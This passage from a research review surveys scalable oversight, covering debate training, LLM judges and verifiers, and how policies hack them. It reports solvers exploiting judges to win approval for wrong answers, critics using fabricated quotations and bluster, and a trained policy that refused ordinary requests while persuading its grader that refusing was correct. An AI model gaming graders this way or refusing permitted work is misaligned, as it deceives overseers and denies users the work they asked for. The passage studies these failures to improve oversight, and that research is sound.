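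Training on a fifth of the problems also sped up the hacking. The policy's reward generalized better to unseen problems when it came from a judge than from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across problems, while mathematical skills are more problem-specific. If so, a policy can learn an exploit from a few problems and use it on the rest.

### Whether debate only slowed the training down

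The debate runs differed from the baseline in more than having a critic. To keep the two-player training stable, the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter. They also used only half of each batch to train the solver and the other half to train the critic. Both changes slow the solver's learning, which would delay hacking even without a critic.

Kenton and colleagues report no control run, in the main text or the appendices, that trains a solver alone with the lower learning rate and half the batch. Without that control, slower training could explain part of the delay.

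Several of their results suggest that the lower learning rate is not the whole explanation. If the learning rate alone determined how fast the solvers changed, and the runs were equally long, the debate solver would have changed by the end of training about as much as the baseline solver had a quarter of the way through. Soon after that point, the baseline had nearly reached its 90% rate of false approvals. If the smaller batch also halved the speed of change, the right comparison is with the baseline an eighth of the way through, when it may still have been learning mathematics. The debate solver also seems to have stopped improving, rather than moving slowly towards the same decline. In matches between earlier and later versions of the two players, the solver made little consistent progress after about 40% of training, and accuracy levelled off at the same time.

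Debate training could also fail despite these precautions. In the runs with a weakened judge, described below, the judge's MCC declined much more, even with a critic, than the standard judge's did. The evidence suggests that the critic helped, but doesn't show how much of the slowdown in hacking it caused.

### A weaker judge and a longer debate

The researchers also ran all three procedures with the weakened judge, which could not reason step by step. The solver alone hacked this judge very quickly. A critic slowed the hacking, and a critic followed by a rebuttal slowed it further. With the rebuttal, the policy's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy under the standard judge with a critic alone. The weakened judge's MCC started lower than the standard judge's but declined at about the same rate, which suggests that the rate of decline may matter more than the starting level.

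A rebuttal showed no advantage in preliminary runs with the standard judge. So an extra turn from a stronger model can partly make up for a weaker judge, at least for this pair of models. The comparison has a smaller version of the earlier problem, since a third turn cuts the share of the batch that trains the first solution from a half to a third.

Adding a rebuttal did not make the arguments more honest. The critic invented quotations from the solution and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and the solver answered with capital letters and accusations of its own. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics than it had with the critic alone, perhaps because the two sides' bluster offset each other.

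Instructions had little lasting effect on either player. In the standard prompt, the researchers told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, because confirming them brought no reward. When the researchers told the solver to give convincing wrong answers, it soon learned in training to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy recovered to about the usual level. They call this a fairly mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a habit learned in training.

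### Critics that hack the judge

A critic trained to win has an incentive to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic's replies grew longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured the longer argument. Kenton and colleagues write in a post about the work that accuracy then collapsed. Their successful runs limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words. They now expect debate training to lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. They acknowledge that a word limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

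The critic has a structural advantage too. It sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any objection.

A further experiment suggests that the judge was a bottleneck. The researchers froze the solver and trained a critic with the answer key. The critic learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it improved only slowly when they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict. In terms of Elasky and colleagues' "usable advantage", the critic could learn the necessary skill, but the judge did not use it well.

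Kenton and colleagues contrast their findings with a concurrent experiment in which the critic did hack the judge. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was both solver and critic on the harder questions from a standard set of competition maths problems, and Llama 3.1 8B was the judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotional language. In the longer version of the debate, it first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions, and its accuracy fell sharply after about 50 training steps.

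The solver's accuracy still rose, ending between that of a solver trained with the judge alone and that of one trained with the answer key. A stronger judge, the same model as the debaters, also came to reject correct solutions more often, but more gradually.

The researchers ran each procedure only once, and they put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the lone solver. Kenton and colleagues also object that the solver could already do most of the problems, and that the researchers created room for improvement by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens. Some of the rise may therefore come from the model learning to reason within that limit.

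### How a policy can improve while its judge gets worse

A policy can learn more mathematics from a judge that is wrong more often. Rad and colleagues found that training favours correct answers as long as the judge's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate, even if the judge rejects most correct answers. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, similarly says that the judge only has to be informative on average.

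The table gives three invented judges for a policy that is right 70% of the time.

| | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judge's accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90% | 30% | 84% | 0.60 |
| After the critic has hacked the judge | 20% | 5% | 42.5% | 0.15 |
| After the solver has hacked the judge | 95% | 90% | 69.5% | 0.05 |

The judge that the critic has hacked is wrong more than half of the time, but it is still four times as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one, so training still favours correct answers, though with a weaker signal. If the policy improves to 80% correct, this judge's accuracy falls further, to 35%, because it has more correct answers to reject. The judge that the solver has hacked is much more accurate but trains the policy less well.

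After training, the developer throws away the critic's part of the debate, but people will read the solver's answers, including any tricks in them. Kenton and colleagues therefore care little what the critic does as long as the solver's first answer is sound. This is reasonable up to a point, but the same weights have learned both roles, and nobody has shown that the critic's habits stay out of the solver's answers. A critic that gets the judge to reject everything would also stop the learning, since J would be zero.

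For these reasons, the judge's accuracy is a poor measure of whether debate training works. Arnesen and colleagues had reported that judge accuracy rose, but their debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment could not show whether training improves the answers a model chooses to give.

### Adding a critic without training it

Debate training is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment studied it in 2026 by selecting from a large pool of answers instead of using reinforcement learning. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, at a cost of about $500. A smaller Qwen model then scored every exchange.

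Suppose the 50 solutions are ranked by score, with rank 50 the best. The best of n random draws, with replacement, is the solution of rank i with probability

(i/50)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/50)ⁿ

Each solution has a 2% chance of being selected when n = 1, but the one the judge scores highest has an 18% chance when n = 10. Raising n therefore imitates a solver that has been trained more to get high scores from the judge. The researchers could do the same for the critic by favouring the critiques that lowered the judge's score most, and could vary the strength of selection separately for the solver and the critic.

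The experiment used 28 questions from three collections: programming problems, abstract grid puzzles, and proofs in the formal language Lean. Selecting solutions by the judge's score alone lowered accuracy on programming but raised it by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles, so optimising against a weak judge does not always reduce accuracy. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy and removed the decline on programming. Choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones made no clear difference on any of the three collections. A rebuttal helped on programming and the grid puzzles but did harm on the proofs.

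Some of debate's benefit might have come from the extra computation. When the researchers gave the solver as many additional tokens as a debate would use, debate still did better on programming and the puzzles, but on the proofs the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

In a follow-up analysis posted under the report, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques helped a great deal, while searching for the strongest critique added very little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. The critiques may have worked mainly by making a noisy judge more consistent, which would explain why ordinary ones are enough.

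This is hard to reconcile with the preliminary runs in which Kenton and colleagues used a frozen critic. Those runs did no better than the solver alone, and the researchers concluded that the critic has to train along with the solver. The amount of optimization pressure may explain the difference. Over a long training run, a solver can learn a trick and use it on every problem, whereas choosing among 50 solutions cannot produce a trick that the model would almost never write. A critic that never adapts may keep missing the trick. Arcadia Alignment likewise suggests that training the critic might start to help once the solver has learned to beat the untrained one.

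The critics in these experiments also couldn't reason privately before responding. They often listed several supposed flaws before finding a real one, and by then the judge had reason to distrust them. With so few questions, a small benefit from better critiques could easily have gone unnoticed.

### A model that grades itself

When only one model is available for training, it can serve as its own judge, so the judge and the model being trained are the same size. Zhou (2026) studied this in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on grade-school mathematics. The model wrote four answers to each question and judged them without an answer key. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely.

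After two rounds, the share of answers that the judge accepted had risen from 0.716 to 0.938, while the share that were correct went from 0.209 to 0.202. Using the judge as the reward evidently caused this divergence, because it did not occur when Zhou used the answer key as the reward in an otherwise identical experiment. In that experiment, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points.

The difference between acceptance and accuracy has a simple upper limit. If a is the policy's accuracy,

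acceptance rate − a = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR ≤ 1 − a

where FPR is the share of wrong answers accepted and FNR the share of correct answers rejected. A judge can overstate a policy's accuracy only by accepting wrong answers, so the overstatement cannot exceed the share of answers that are wrong. Here the limit was 0.791, and the actual difference reached 0.735.

The accuracy was so low because Zhou made the model answer without reasoning, to leave plenty of room for error. With reasoning, it was right about 84% of the time on a related set of problems, and the difference was only 0.086. The dramatic figure therefore comes from an artificial restriction, though a policy at the limit of its ability might be in a similar position even when allowed to reason.

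The exploits also worked on judges that had taken no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before → after the policy's training |
|---|---|
| The model itself (4B) | 65% → 91% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% → 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% → 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% → 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% → 92% |
| Unanimous vote of the 4B model, Llama and Gemma | 44% → 55% |

A larger judge or a mixed panel caught more of the errors but still missed many. Using the unanimous panel as the reward did not help either, because the policy learned to satisfy all three judges. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, and a 14-billion-parameter judge outside the panel also accepted wrong answers more often. Whether a run shows the inflation depends partly on chance. When Zhou repeated the self-grading experiment with a Gemma model, it appeared in three of five runs.

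The judge accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers even when told to recompute the answer and reject when in doubt, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before making any comparison. It could solve 93% of the problems when it reasoned for itself, but seeing a finished solution seems to have made it more likely to agree. When the training reward came from a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, the inflation never appeared.

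Having the judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can do the task, which a weak judge often cannot. On problems beyond its ability, a judge that compares answers with its own will reject the correct ones, and the policy will learn nothing new from those problems. In Zhou's programming experiments, judges picked the best of 16 programs. Writing its own solution first reduced the overstatement for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 0.378 to 0.227. For a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own programs were mostly wrong, the overstatement rose from 0.588 to 0.637.

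### Small judges on tasks without an answer key

In all the experiments so far, researchers could at least measure results against a right answer. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used general chatbot requests, such as requests for essays and advice. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers treated a larger model's scores as correct. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Some of these small judges gave a score directly. Others, trained on the large judge's reasoning as well as its scores, wrote out their reasoning first. The researchers then trained three different policies using the small judges' scores as the reward.

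The policies hacked every judge that scored directly, whatever its size. They ended up with nearly perfect scores from the small judge, while their scores from the large judge fell. Larger training judges delayed this decline and let the scores peak higher, much as larger reward models had in 2022. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the policies' scores from the large judge kept rising.

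Agreement with the large judge on ordinary answers did not predict any of this. (The agreement figures are a standard coefficient multiplied by 100, so 100 is perfect.)

| Small judge | Agreement on ordinary answers | Policy's final score from the large judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, scores directly | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, scores directly with a marking guide for each request | 89.7 | Low |
| 8B, reasons, but never saw the large judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Low |
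| 4B, reasons, trained on the large judge's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, reasons, trained on the large judge's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

A developer who chose a judge by agreement alone would have picked the 14-billion-parameter judge with the marking guide, which failed, over the 4-billion-parameter judge, which seemed to succeed. That apparent success took a lot of compute. Each reasoning judge wrote hundreds of words per verdict, and running it took as many machines as training the policy.

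Liu and colleagues read the output of the policy with the most striking results, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Across more than 100 answers they inspected, it consistently declined ordinary requests and surrounded the refusal with text meant to convince a grader that refusing was correct. The large judge gave these answers high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. On a public benchmark with a different judge, GPT-4.1, the same policy beat the reference model in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons and ranked above several much stronger models.

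The reasoning judges may have led the policy to this exploit because they matched the large judge more closely and so were more likely to share its errors. A policy that fools a less closely matched judge tends to exploit errors that the large judge doesn't make, so its score from the large judge falls.

The same problem could affect the next stage of debate research. For tasks without an answer key, Kenton and colleagues propose training with small models and using a more powerful judge, held out from training, as a substitute for the truth. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, scores from such a judge would have improved steadily even though the policy had stopped writing the essays, which became clear only from reading the answers.

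## Trained judges facing newer and stronger models

A judge can become less accurate even if no policy has trained against it. Developers train judges on the answers of existing models and then use them on better models, which make different mistakes. This mismatch between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called distribution shift.

Judge hacking differs from the problem of judging a newly released model, because it arises when training rewards the policy for mistakes the judge accepts. A newly released model hasn't been trained against the judge, so any overlap between its mistakes and the judge's weaknesses has some other cause. The developer can measure the judge's loss of accuracy once, on a labelled sample of the new model's answers, and the result will stay valid until the next model arrives. When the judge supplies the training reward, both problems can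 occur together, because a policy that is learning to exploit the judge may also be getting better at the task.

### How quickly a trained judge goes out of date

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured how a judge handles the shift to newer and stronger models that haven't been trained against it. They split nine models into two groups by how often a single attempt solved an olympiad-style maths problem. The weak models, which were older or smaller, succeeded 17–26% of the time, and the strong ones 42–50%. The judge saw one correct and one wrong answer from the same model and had to pick the correct one. The questions were the same for both groups. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

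The researchers trained three judges on about 70,000 pairs from either weak or strong models, leaving out each judge's own answers. They used three recipes. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the judge imitates written judgments by GPT-4o that reached the right verdict. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer those judgments to ones that reached the wrong verdict. The third recipe combines the two. These are the scores on questions that the judges had not seen in training:

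| Judge | Recipe | Trained on weak models, judging weak | Trained on weak models, judging strong | Trained on strong models, judging strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | SFT | 46.1% | 41.9% | 42.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | DPO | 39.4% | 33.9% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 58.5% | 55.3% | 59.3% |
| Ministral 8B | SFT | 45.9% | 41.9% | 43.9% |
| Ministral 8B | DPO | 56.4% | 54.9% | 59.2% |
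| Ministral 8B | Both | 56.7% | 53.3% | 60.9% |
| Mistral 24B | SFT | 47.5% | 46.6% | 47.7% |
| Mistral 24B | DPO | 68.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Mistral 24B | Both | 71.4% | 65.2% | 71.1% |

For each row of the table, FutureProof is the old judge's accuracy on strong answers minus its accuracy on weak ones, and RefreshAdvantage is the accuracy gained on strong answers by training on strong answers instead of weak ones. For Mistral 24B with DPO, FutureProof is 65.4 − 68.6 = −3.2 points and RefreshAdvantage is 69.7 − 65.4 = +4.3 points (+4.4 before rounding). Across the table, FutureProof ranges from −0.9 to −6.2 and RefreshAdvantage from +0.3 to +7.6. The test has 2,500 pairs, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one point, and the smallest gains may be noise.

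Most of the negative FutureProof score could come from strong models' answers being harder to tell apart, rather than from outdated training. The same three models, before any training as judges, also did worse on strong models' answers, by 2.7 to 4.7 points. Their average drop was 3.5 points, compared with 3.6 for the trained judges. RefreshAdvantage is a better measure of ageing because it compares both judges on the same test.

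By that measure, the judges became somewhat outdated, but not badly. Mistral 24B scored 38.0% on strong answers before training. DPO on weak answers raised this by 27 points and DPO on strong answers by 32, so training on weak answers gave most of the benefit of training on strong ones. The effects were smaller still on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, where scores dropped by 0.1 to 1.8 points and retraining raised them by 1.3 to 4.4.

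Retraining a judge on strong answers did little harm to its accuracy on weak ones, which changed by −3.3 to +2.1 points on the maths problems. A developer can therefore usually replace the old judge instead of keeping both. Giving the old judge a shorter round of training on strong answers worked less well. Singh and colleagues conclude that it improves future-proofing, but on unseen questions it recovered only 3.3 of the 7.0 points that full retraining gave Llama, 0.7 of 4.4 for Mistral 24B, and nothing for Ministral.

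Trained judges' scores often drop more on new questions than on answers from new models. Singh and colleagues also tested the judges on new answers to questions from their training set. Mistral 24B, trained on strong answers with both methods, scored 81.3% on those and 71.1% on unseen questions. An untrained Mistral 24B did about equally well on both sets, so the gap was not due to harder questions. The trained judge had apparently learned something specific to its training questions, perhaps their answers.

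The study covers only a modest step up in ability. Some of the strong models have 7 or 12 billion parameters, so the largest judge was not clearly weaker than the models it judged. The format also helped the judges, because one answer in every pair was correct. A judge that accepts or rejects each answer separately can accept the wrong answer as well as the correct one.

### Why better models make mistakes that are harder to catch

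In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on single answers. They had 15 models, from 2 billion parameters to GPT-4o, solve maths, knowledge and reasoning problems and then judge one another's solutions. None of the models had special training as a judge. To compare generators fairly, the researchers measured error detection only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once.

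Verifiers caught a much smaller share of stronger generators' errors. Qwen2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by Llama 3.1 8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3 32B. Verifiers also accepted slightly more of the stronger generators' correct solutions.

The researchers' explanation is that weak models often contradict themselves or make other errors that are visible on the surface. A strong model may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from there, so the solution looks sound throughout. The researchers had another language model label the solutions, and by its labels, surface errors became rarer as generators improved. The sneaky solutions from late in prover-verifier training had the same form as these strong-model solutions, but they came from a model trained to deceive, whereas here the change came with ability alone.

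A stronger verifier is only a partial remedy. Models that solved more problems were also better judges, but the relationship depended on difficulty. It was roughly linear on problems of medium difficulty. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% however capable the verifier was. Verifiers tended to work out their own answer for comparison, and on hard problems that answer was often wrong. About 39% of the correct solutions they rejected in the hard set involved such a mistake.

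Zhou and colleagues also used verifiers to filter a generator's answers, keeping only the accepted ones. GPT-4o was usually a better filter than Qwen2.5 7B, but the difference shrank as the generator improved, because neither then improved accuracy much. A calculation with invented true positive rates shows why. Suppose a generator is right half the time, and the verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 32% of its wrong ones. Filtering raises accuracy from 50% to 74%. If a better generator is right 80% of the time, and the verifier accepts 98% of its correct answers and 83% of its wrong ones, filtering raises accuracy only from 80% to about 83%.

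### Mistakes that judge and model share

The steepest drop in that example involved two Qwen models, and models from one developer may share blind spots. In Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, the measure of such overlap is CAPA, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracies:

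CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and their errors are independent, both will be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on another 1.3%, so chance agreement is 65.3%. If they instead agree on 80% of questions, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / 0.347, or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to each option.

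Nine judges then marked free-text answers from a range of models without an answer key. They gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, and the correlation between marks and similarity of errors was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B judged 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although on the multiple-choice version of the questions Qwen2.5 7B got only 41% right and Llama 3.1 70B got 51%.

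The researchers also divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Errors were more alike in the more accurate groups. In a preliminary check, question difficulty explained little of this pattern. Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the overlap.

This trend is more worrying for a panel of equally strong models than for a small judge, since Goel and colleagues compared models of similar ability. A much weaker judge may have quite different blind spots from the model it judges, which could be an advantage. Kirchner and colleagues gave a related reason for the failure of their equal-sized verifier. But a weak judge also misses errors because it cannot follow the reasoning, however different its blind spots are. The evidence is correlational and comes from multiple-choice questions, so it does not show how much of a judge's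 error on long solutions is due to shared blind spots.

### What an outclassed judge saves in expert labels

A developer can correct for a judge's bias with a small number of expert labels. The judge first marks a large sample of the new model's answers. Experts then mark a small sample that the judge has also marked, and the average difference between the judge's marks and theirs estimates the judge's bias. Subtracting this bias from the judge's overall average gives an unbiased estimate of the model's accuracy. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves a limit on how many expert labels any such method can save.

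Let b be the share of the new model's answers that are correct, A the share on which the judge's verdict matches the truth, and ρ the correlation between verdict and truth. For yes-or-no verdicts, ρ is the same as the MCC. The theorem states that

if 0.5 ≤ A ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5.

The researchers also show that the judge can reduce the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). A judge that is right no more often than the model it evaluates can therefore at most halve that number. A developer who would have needed 1,000 expert labels still needs at least 500, even with a million verdicts from the judge.

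If a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, ρ² is 0.63 for a model that is right 60% of the time, and 370 labels with the judge are as useful as 1,000 without it. For a model that is right 90% of the time, wrong answers are rarer, so ρ² falls to 0.39 and the developer needs 610 labels. A judge that accepts everything meets the theorem's condition because A then equals b, but it saves no labels.

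The result has several assumptions:

- Each answer is simply right or wrong, and so is each verdict. A similar theorem covers graded verdicts, but only for the standard correction method.
- The experts label a random sample of answers.
- The estimate has to be unbiased, and the method uses only the scores, not the content of the questions.
- The judge's agreement with the truth is no higher than the model's accuracy.

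The last assumption matters most for scalable oversight, which relies on checking being easier than solving. If the judge makes only a fifth as many errors as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 10. Dorner and colleagues acknowledge this exception. In their experiments on knowledge questions and chatbot comparisons, yes-or-no verdicts more than doubled the value of the labels only when a leading model judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. But in the knowledge test, judging an answer meant answering the question, so checking could not be easier than solving.

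The theorem limits how efficiently a developer can measure a model's accuracy, but not what a policy can learn from a judge. Rad and colleagues found that this learning depends on whether J is positive. Even so, checking whether an old judge still works on a new model requires correct labels for the new model's answers, and retraining the judge requires many more.

### Retraining the verifier as the generator improves

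In prover-verifier training, the verifier keeps up with the prover because an answer key labels every new solution. Mathematical proofs have no final answer to compare with a key. For *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore first had human experts score model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed). They trained the verifier to write an analysis of a proof and score the proof, with a higher reward the closer its score was to the expert's.

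A verifier can earn this reward by scoring a flawed proof correctly while describing flaws that aren't there. The researchers therefore had experts grade the analyses too, and trained a meta-verifier to check whether the reported flaws exist and justify the score. When they added the meta-verifier's grade to the reward, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier itself measured that improvement, so part of it may come from the verifier learning to satisfy its grader.

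The verifier then served as the reward model for a proof generator. As the generator improved, it wrote proofs with flaws that the verifier often missed in one reading. The researchers labelled these proofs automatically:

1. The verifier analyses the same proof many times.
2. For each analysis that reports a flaw, several meta-verifications vote on whether the flaw is real.
3. If enough confirmed analyses give the lowest score, that score becomes the label.
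4. If no analysis reports a confirmed flaw, the proof gets a 1.
5. Any other proof goes to a human expert or is discarded.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. It relies on the fact that many analyses find more flaws than one, and that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding it. If each analysis has a 5% chance of finding a given flaw, 64 analyses will all miss it about 4% of the time.

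That calculation works for flaws that the verifier misses by chance. If the verifier cannot detect a flaw, every analysis misses it, the proof is labeled 1, and the next verifier trains on the wrong label. Discarding the unresolved cases may also remove some of the most useful examples. Shao and colleagues write that the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment in quality checks, but they give no figure for flaws that only the experts noticed.

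The results suggest that such blind spots did not ruin the training. Human experts graded the competition proofs, so the verifier was not the only judge of success. The final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam undergraduate competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs for the solved problems passed all 64 verification attempts, and for the unsolved problems it usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

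The experiment did not include a comparison run with a frozen verifier, so it is unclear how much the retraining contributed. The verifier was also not small relative to the generator, because each generator started from the current verifier's weights and the final system used a single model for both jobs. The experiment shows that a verifier can keep up with a generator built from the same model for several rounds, but it does not show that a small verifier can keep up with a much larger generator.

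### Where the new labels come from

Human experts can still label competition proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that Aletheia, an agent that generates, verifies and revises proofs, has moved from olympiad problems to research mathematics, where far fewer people can label a proof. Recent work uses several substitutes for expert labels.

Some verifiers still depend partly on human judgment. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier trained with about 2,000 expert annotations. Most of the annotated proofs were wrong, which would have taught the verifier to reject too many proofs, so the researchers had models repair the faulty ones using the experts' suggestions. Models including GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro then decided which repairs were correct. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines agreement among several models with human audits. If strong models'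 errors are becoming more alike, agreement between them will be weaker evidence of correctness, and the audits will have to find more of the errors.

*CoVerRL* (2026) describes a way to train a model without external labels. The model answers a question many times, and the method provisionally treats the most common answer as correct. The model then trains on that answer as both generator and verifier, with the verifier meant to filter out answers that are common but wrong. This can work when the model gives the correct answer more often than any particular wrong one. When its most common answer is wrong, the same model has to detect the error.

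Labels from a weaker model can improve a stronger one. Goel and colleagues trained models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from models of 1 to 3 billion that had already trained on the task. The larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, passing their supervisors' 79.2%. With correct labels, they would have reached 86.3%. They gained more on tasks where their errors differed from their supervisors'.

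A formal proof checker can label proof steps without relying on another model's opinion. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each step of a proof in both ordinary language and the formal language Lean. The models got no feedback from the checker, so their mistakes stayed in. The researchers labelled the ordinary-language version of a step correct if Lean accepted the formal version, and labelled everything from the first failure onwards wrong. This produced 152,000 labelled steps without human annotation.

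A 4-billion-parameter verifier trained on these labels marked every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs, up from 48.2% before training. The same model trained on PRM800K, a large set of human step labels, reached 60.3%. An 8-billion-parameter verifier scored 75.0%, about the same as the 4-billion one. But the held-out proofs came from the same source as the training data. On olympiad proofs graded by people, the small verifier's balanced accuracy was 66.4%, while four leading commercial models scored 81–85%. When the small verifier chose among 16 such proofs, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, barely more than the 32.4% expected by chance.

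Lean's labels are more reliable when it accepts a proof than when it rejects one, because a formal step can fail for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. When Claude Opus 5 audited a sample without seeing the labels, it disputed one of the 52 proofs labelled correct but found no error in 20 of the 47 labelled wrong. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues then removed the categories of failure that mostly came from the formal language. Even in the two largest categories they kept, Opus 5 considered 13 of 30 flagged steps sound.

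All four commercial models disagreed with the labels on the same 26 of the 200 held-out proofs. If their errors were independent, models this accurate would be expected to share fewer than one. The overlap could come from shared blind spots, or from wrong labels that all four were right to contradict. Opus 5, the auditor, is one of the four, so its audit alone cannot settle which explanation is correct.

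The method also requires a task that a machine can at least partly check. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suggest trying test suites for code and simulators for science next. A research plan has neither, so a judge of research plans would still have to learn from people or other models.

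## Whether a small reward model can stand in for the full procedure

An oversight procedure such as debate can also supply training labels. A developer could run debates on thousands of answers, then train a small reward model to predict the verdicts. The reward model would grade the millions of answers that a training run produces, at a fraction of the cost of debating each one. How hard the verdicts are to predict depends on what the reward model is given as input.

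Suppose someone claims that 8,051 has a factor between 80 and 90. A checker who is also given the number 83 needs one division, since 8,051 / 83 = 97. Without it, the checker has to try numbers in the range until one works, which takes a few divisions. But if the number is the product of two random 300-digit primes, no published method finds a factor in a practical time on an ordinary computer, while checking a given factor still takes one division.

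A debate transcript can help a judge evaluate an answer. The original proposal for saving human time kept that help by giving the transcript to a reward predictor, which Irving and colleagues planned to test by showing the same debate to the predictor and to a person. Such a model replaces the human judge, but the debaters still have to argue about every answer. A model that reads only the question and the policy's answer would also remove the need for the debate, but its job is harder because it has no transcript to help it.

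### The complexity argument

Complexity theory gives a reason to doubt that a small model can do without the transcript. The argument has four steps.

1. *What a judge can decide with help.* The judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can decide the problems in the class P. With one prover to supply evidence such as the 83, it can check the claims in NP. Irving and colleagues showed that with two debaters who play optimally, it can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
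2. *What a reward model is.* For questions of a given length, a neural network that outputs a score is a circuit of a certain size. P/poly is the class of problems that circuits of polynomially growing size can solve, with a separate circuit for each length.
3. *What a perfect match would imply.* Suppose that reward models of polynomial size gave the same verdict as an optimal debate on every question and answer. To solve any PSPACE problem, one could give the reward model the question with the answer "yes" and read off the score. All of PSPACE would then lie in P/poly.
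4. *Why that is unlikely.* If PSPACE lay in P/poly, a single prover could write out the right circuit and a judge could check it with a randomised test. A debate of any length would then have no more power than one message from one prover. Most complexity theorists think this is false.

Irving and colleagues use prime numbers to show how debate goes beyond a single prover's evidence. Suppose Alice claims that there are 1,012 primes up to 8,051, when there are 1,011. She has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits that half, and they continue until one number remains, after at most 13 splits. The judge only has to do a few additions and test whether that number is prime. A reward model that saw only the claim would have to count the primes or already know the count.

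Step 4 rests on an unproved conjecture. It would be enough to show that some problem in NP needs circuits larger than any polynomial. But *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) points out that the best lower bound for an explicit problem in NP is only about 5n gates for a question of n bits.

A written solution makes the reward model's task easier because the solution may contain evidence like the 83. Kirchner and colleagues compare their prover-verifier training to learning to check NP claims. But no one knows of a short proof of the prime count that a single prover could write down.

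### How little of a debate the judge has to read

A judge with access to the transcript may need to read very little of it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2026) count the bits of the question and transcript that a judge has to read. In their main technique, cross-examination, Alice claims that a circuit has a certain output and writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts this or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice and the three values at that gate. That comes to log₂(s) + 3 bits for a circuit with s gates, or 23 bits for a circuit with about a million gates.

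A judge who reads a number of bits proportional to log n can provably decide everything that efficient debate can decide. So in theory a reward model can be very small if it reads the debate transcript, but without the transcript it would probably have to be too large to build.

Only the judge does less work. Alice still writes a million values, and Bob has to find the wrong one. The proof assumes that the honest debater can always find the error and that the judge never misreads a bit. Distillation is supposed to remove the debaters' work, which this result does not reduce.

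### What the argument leaves open

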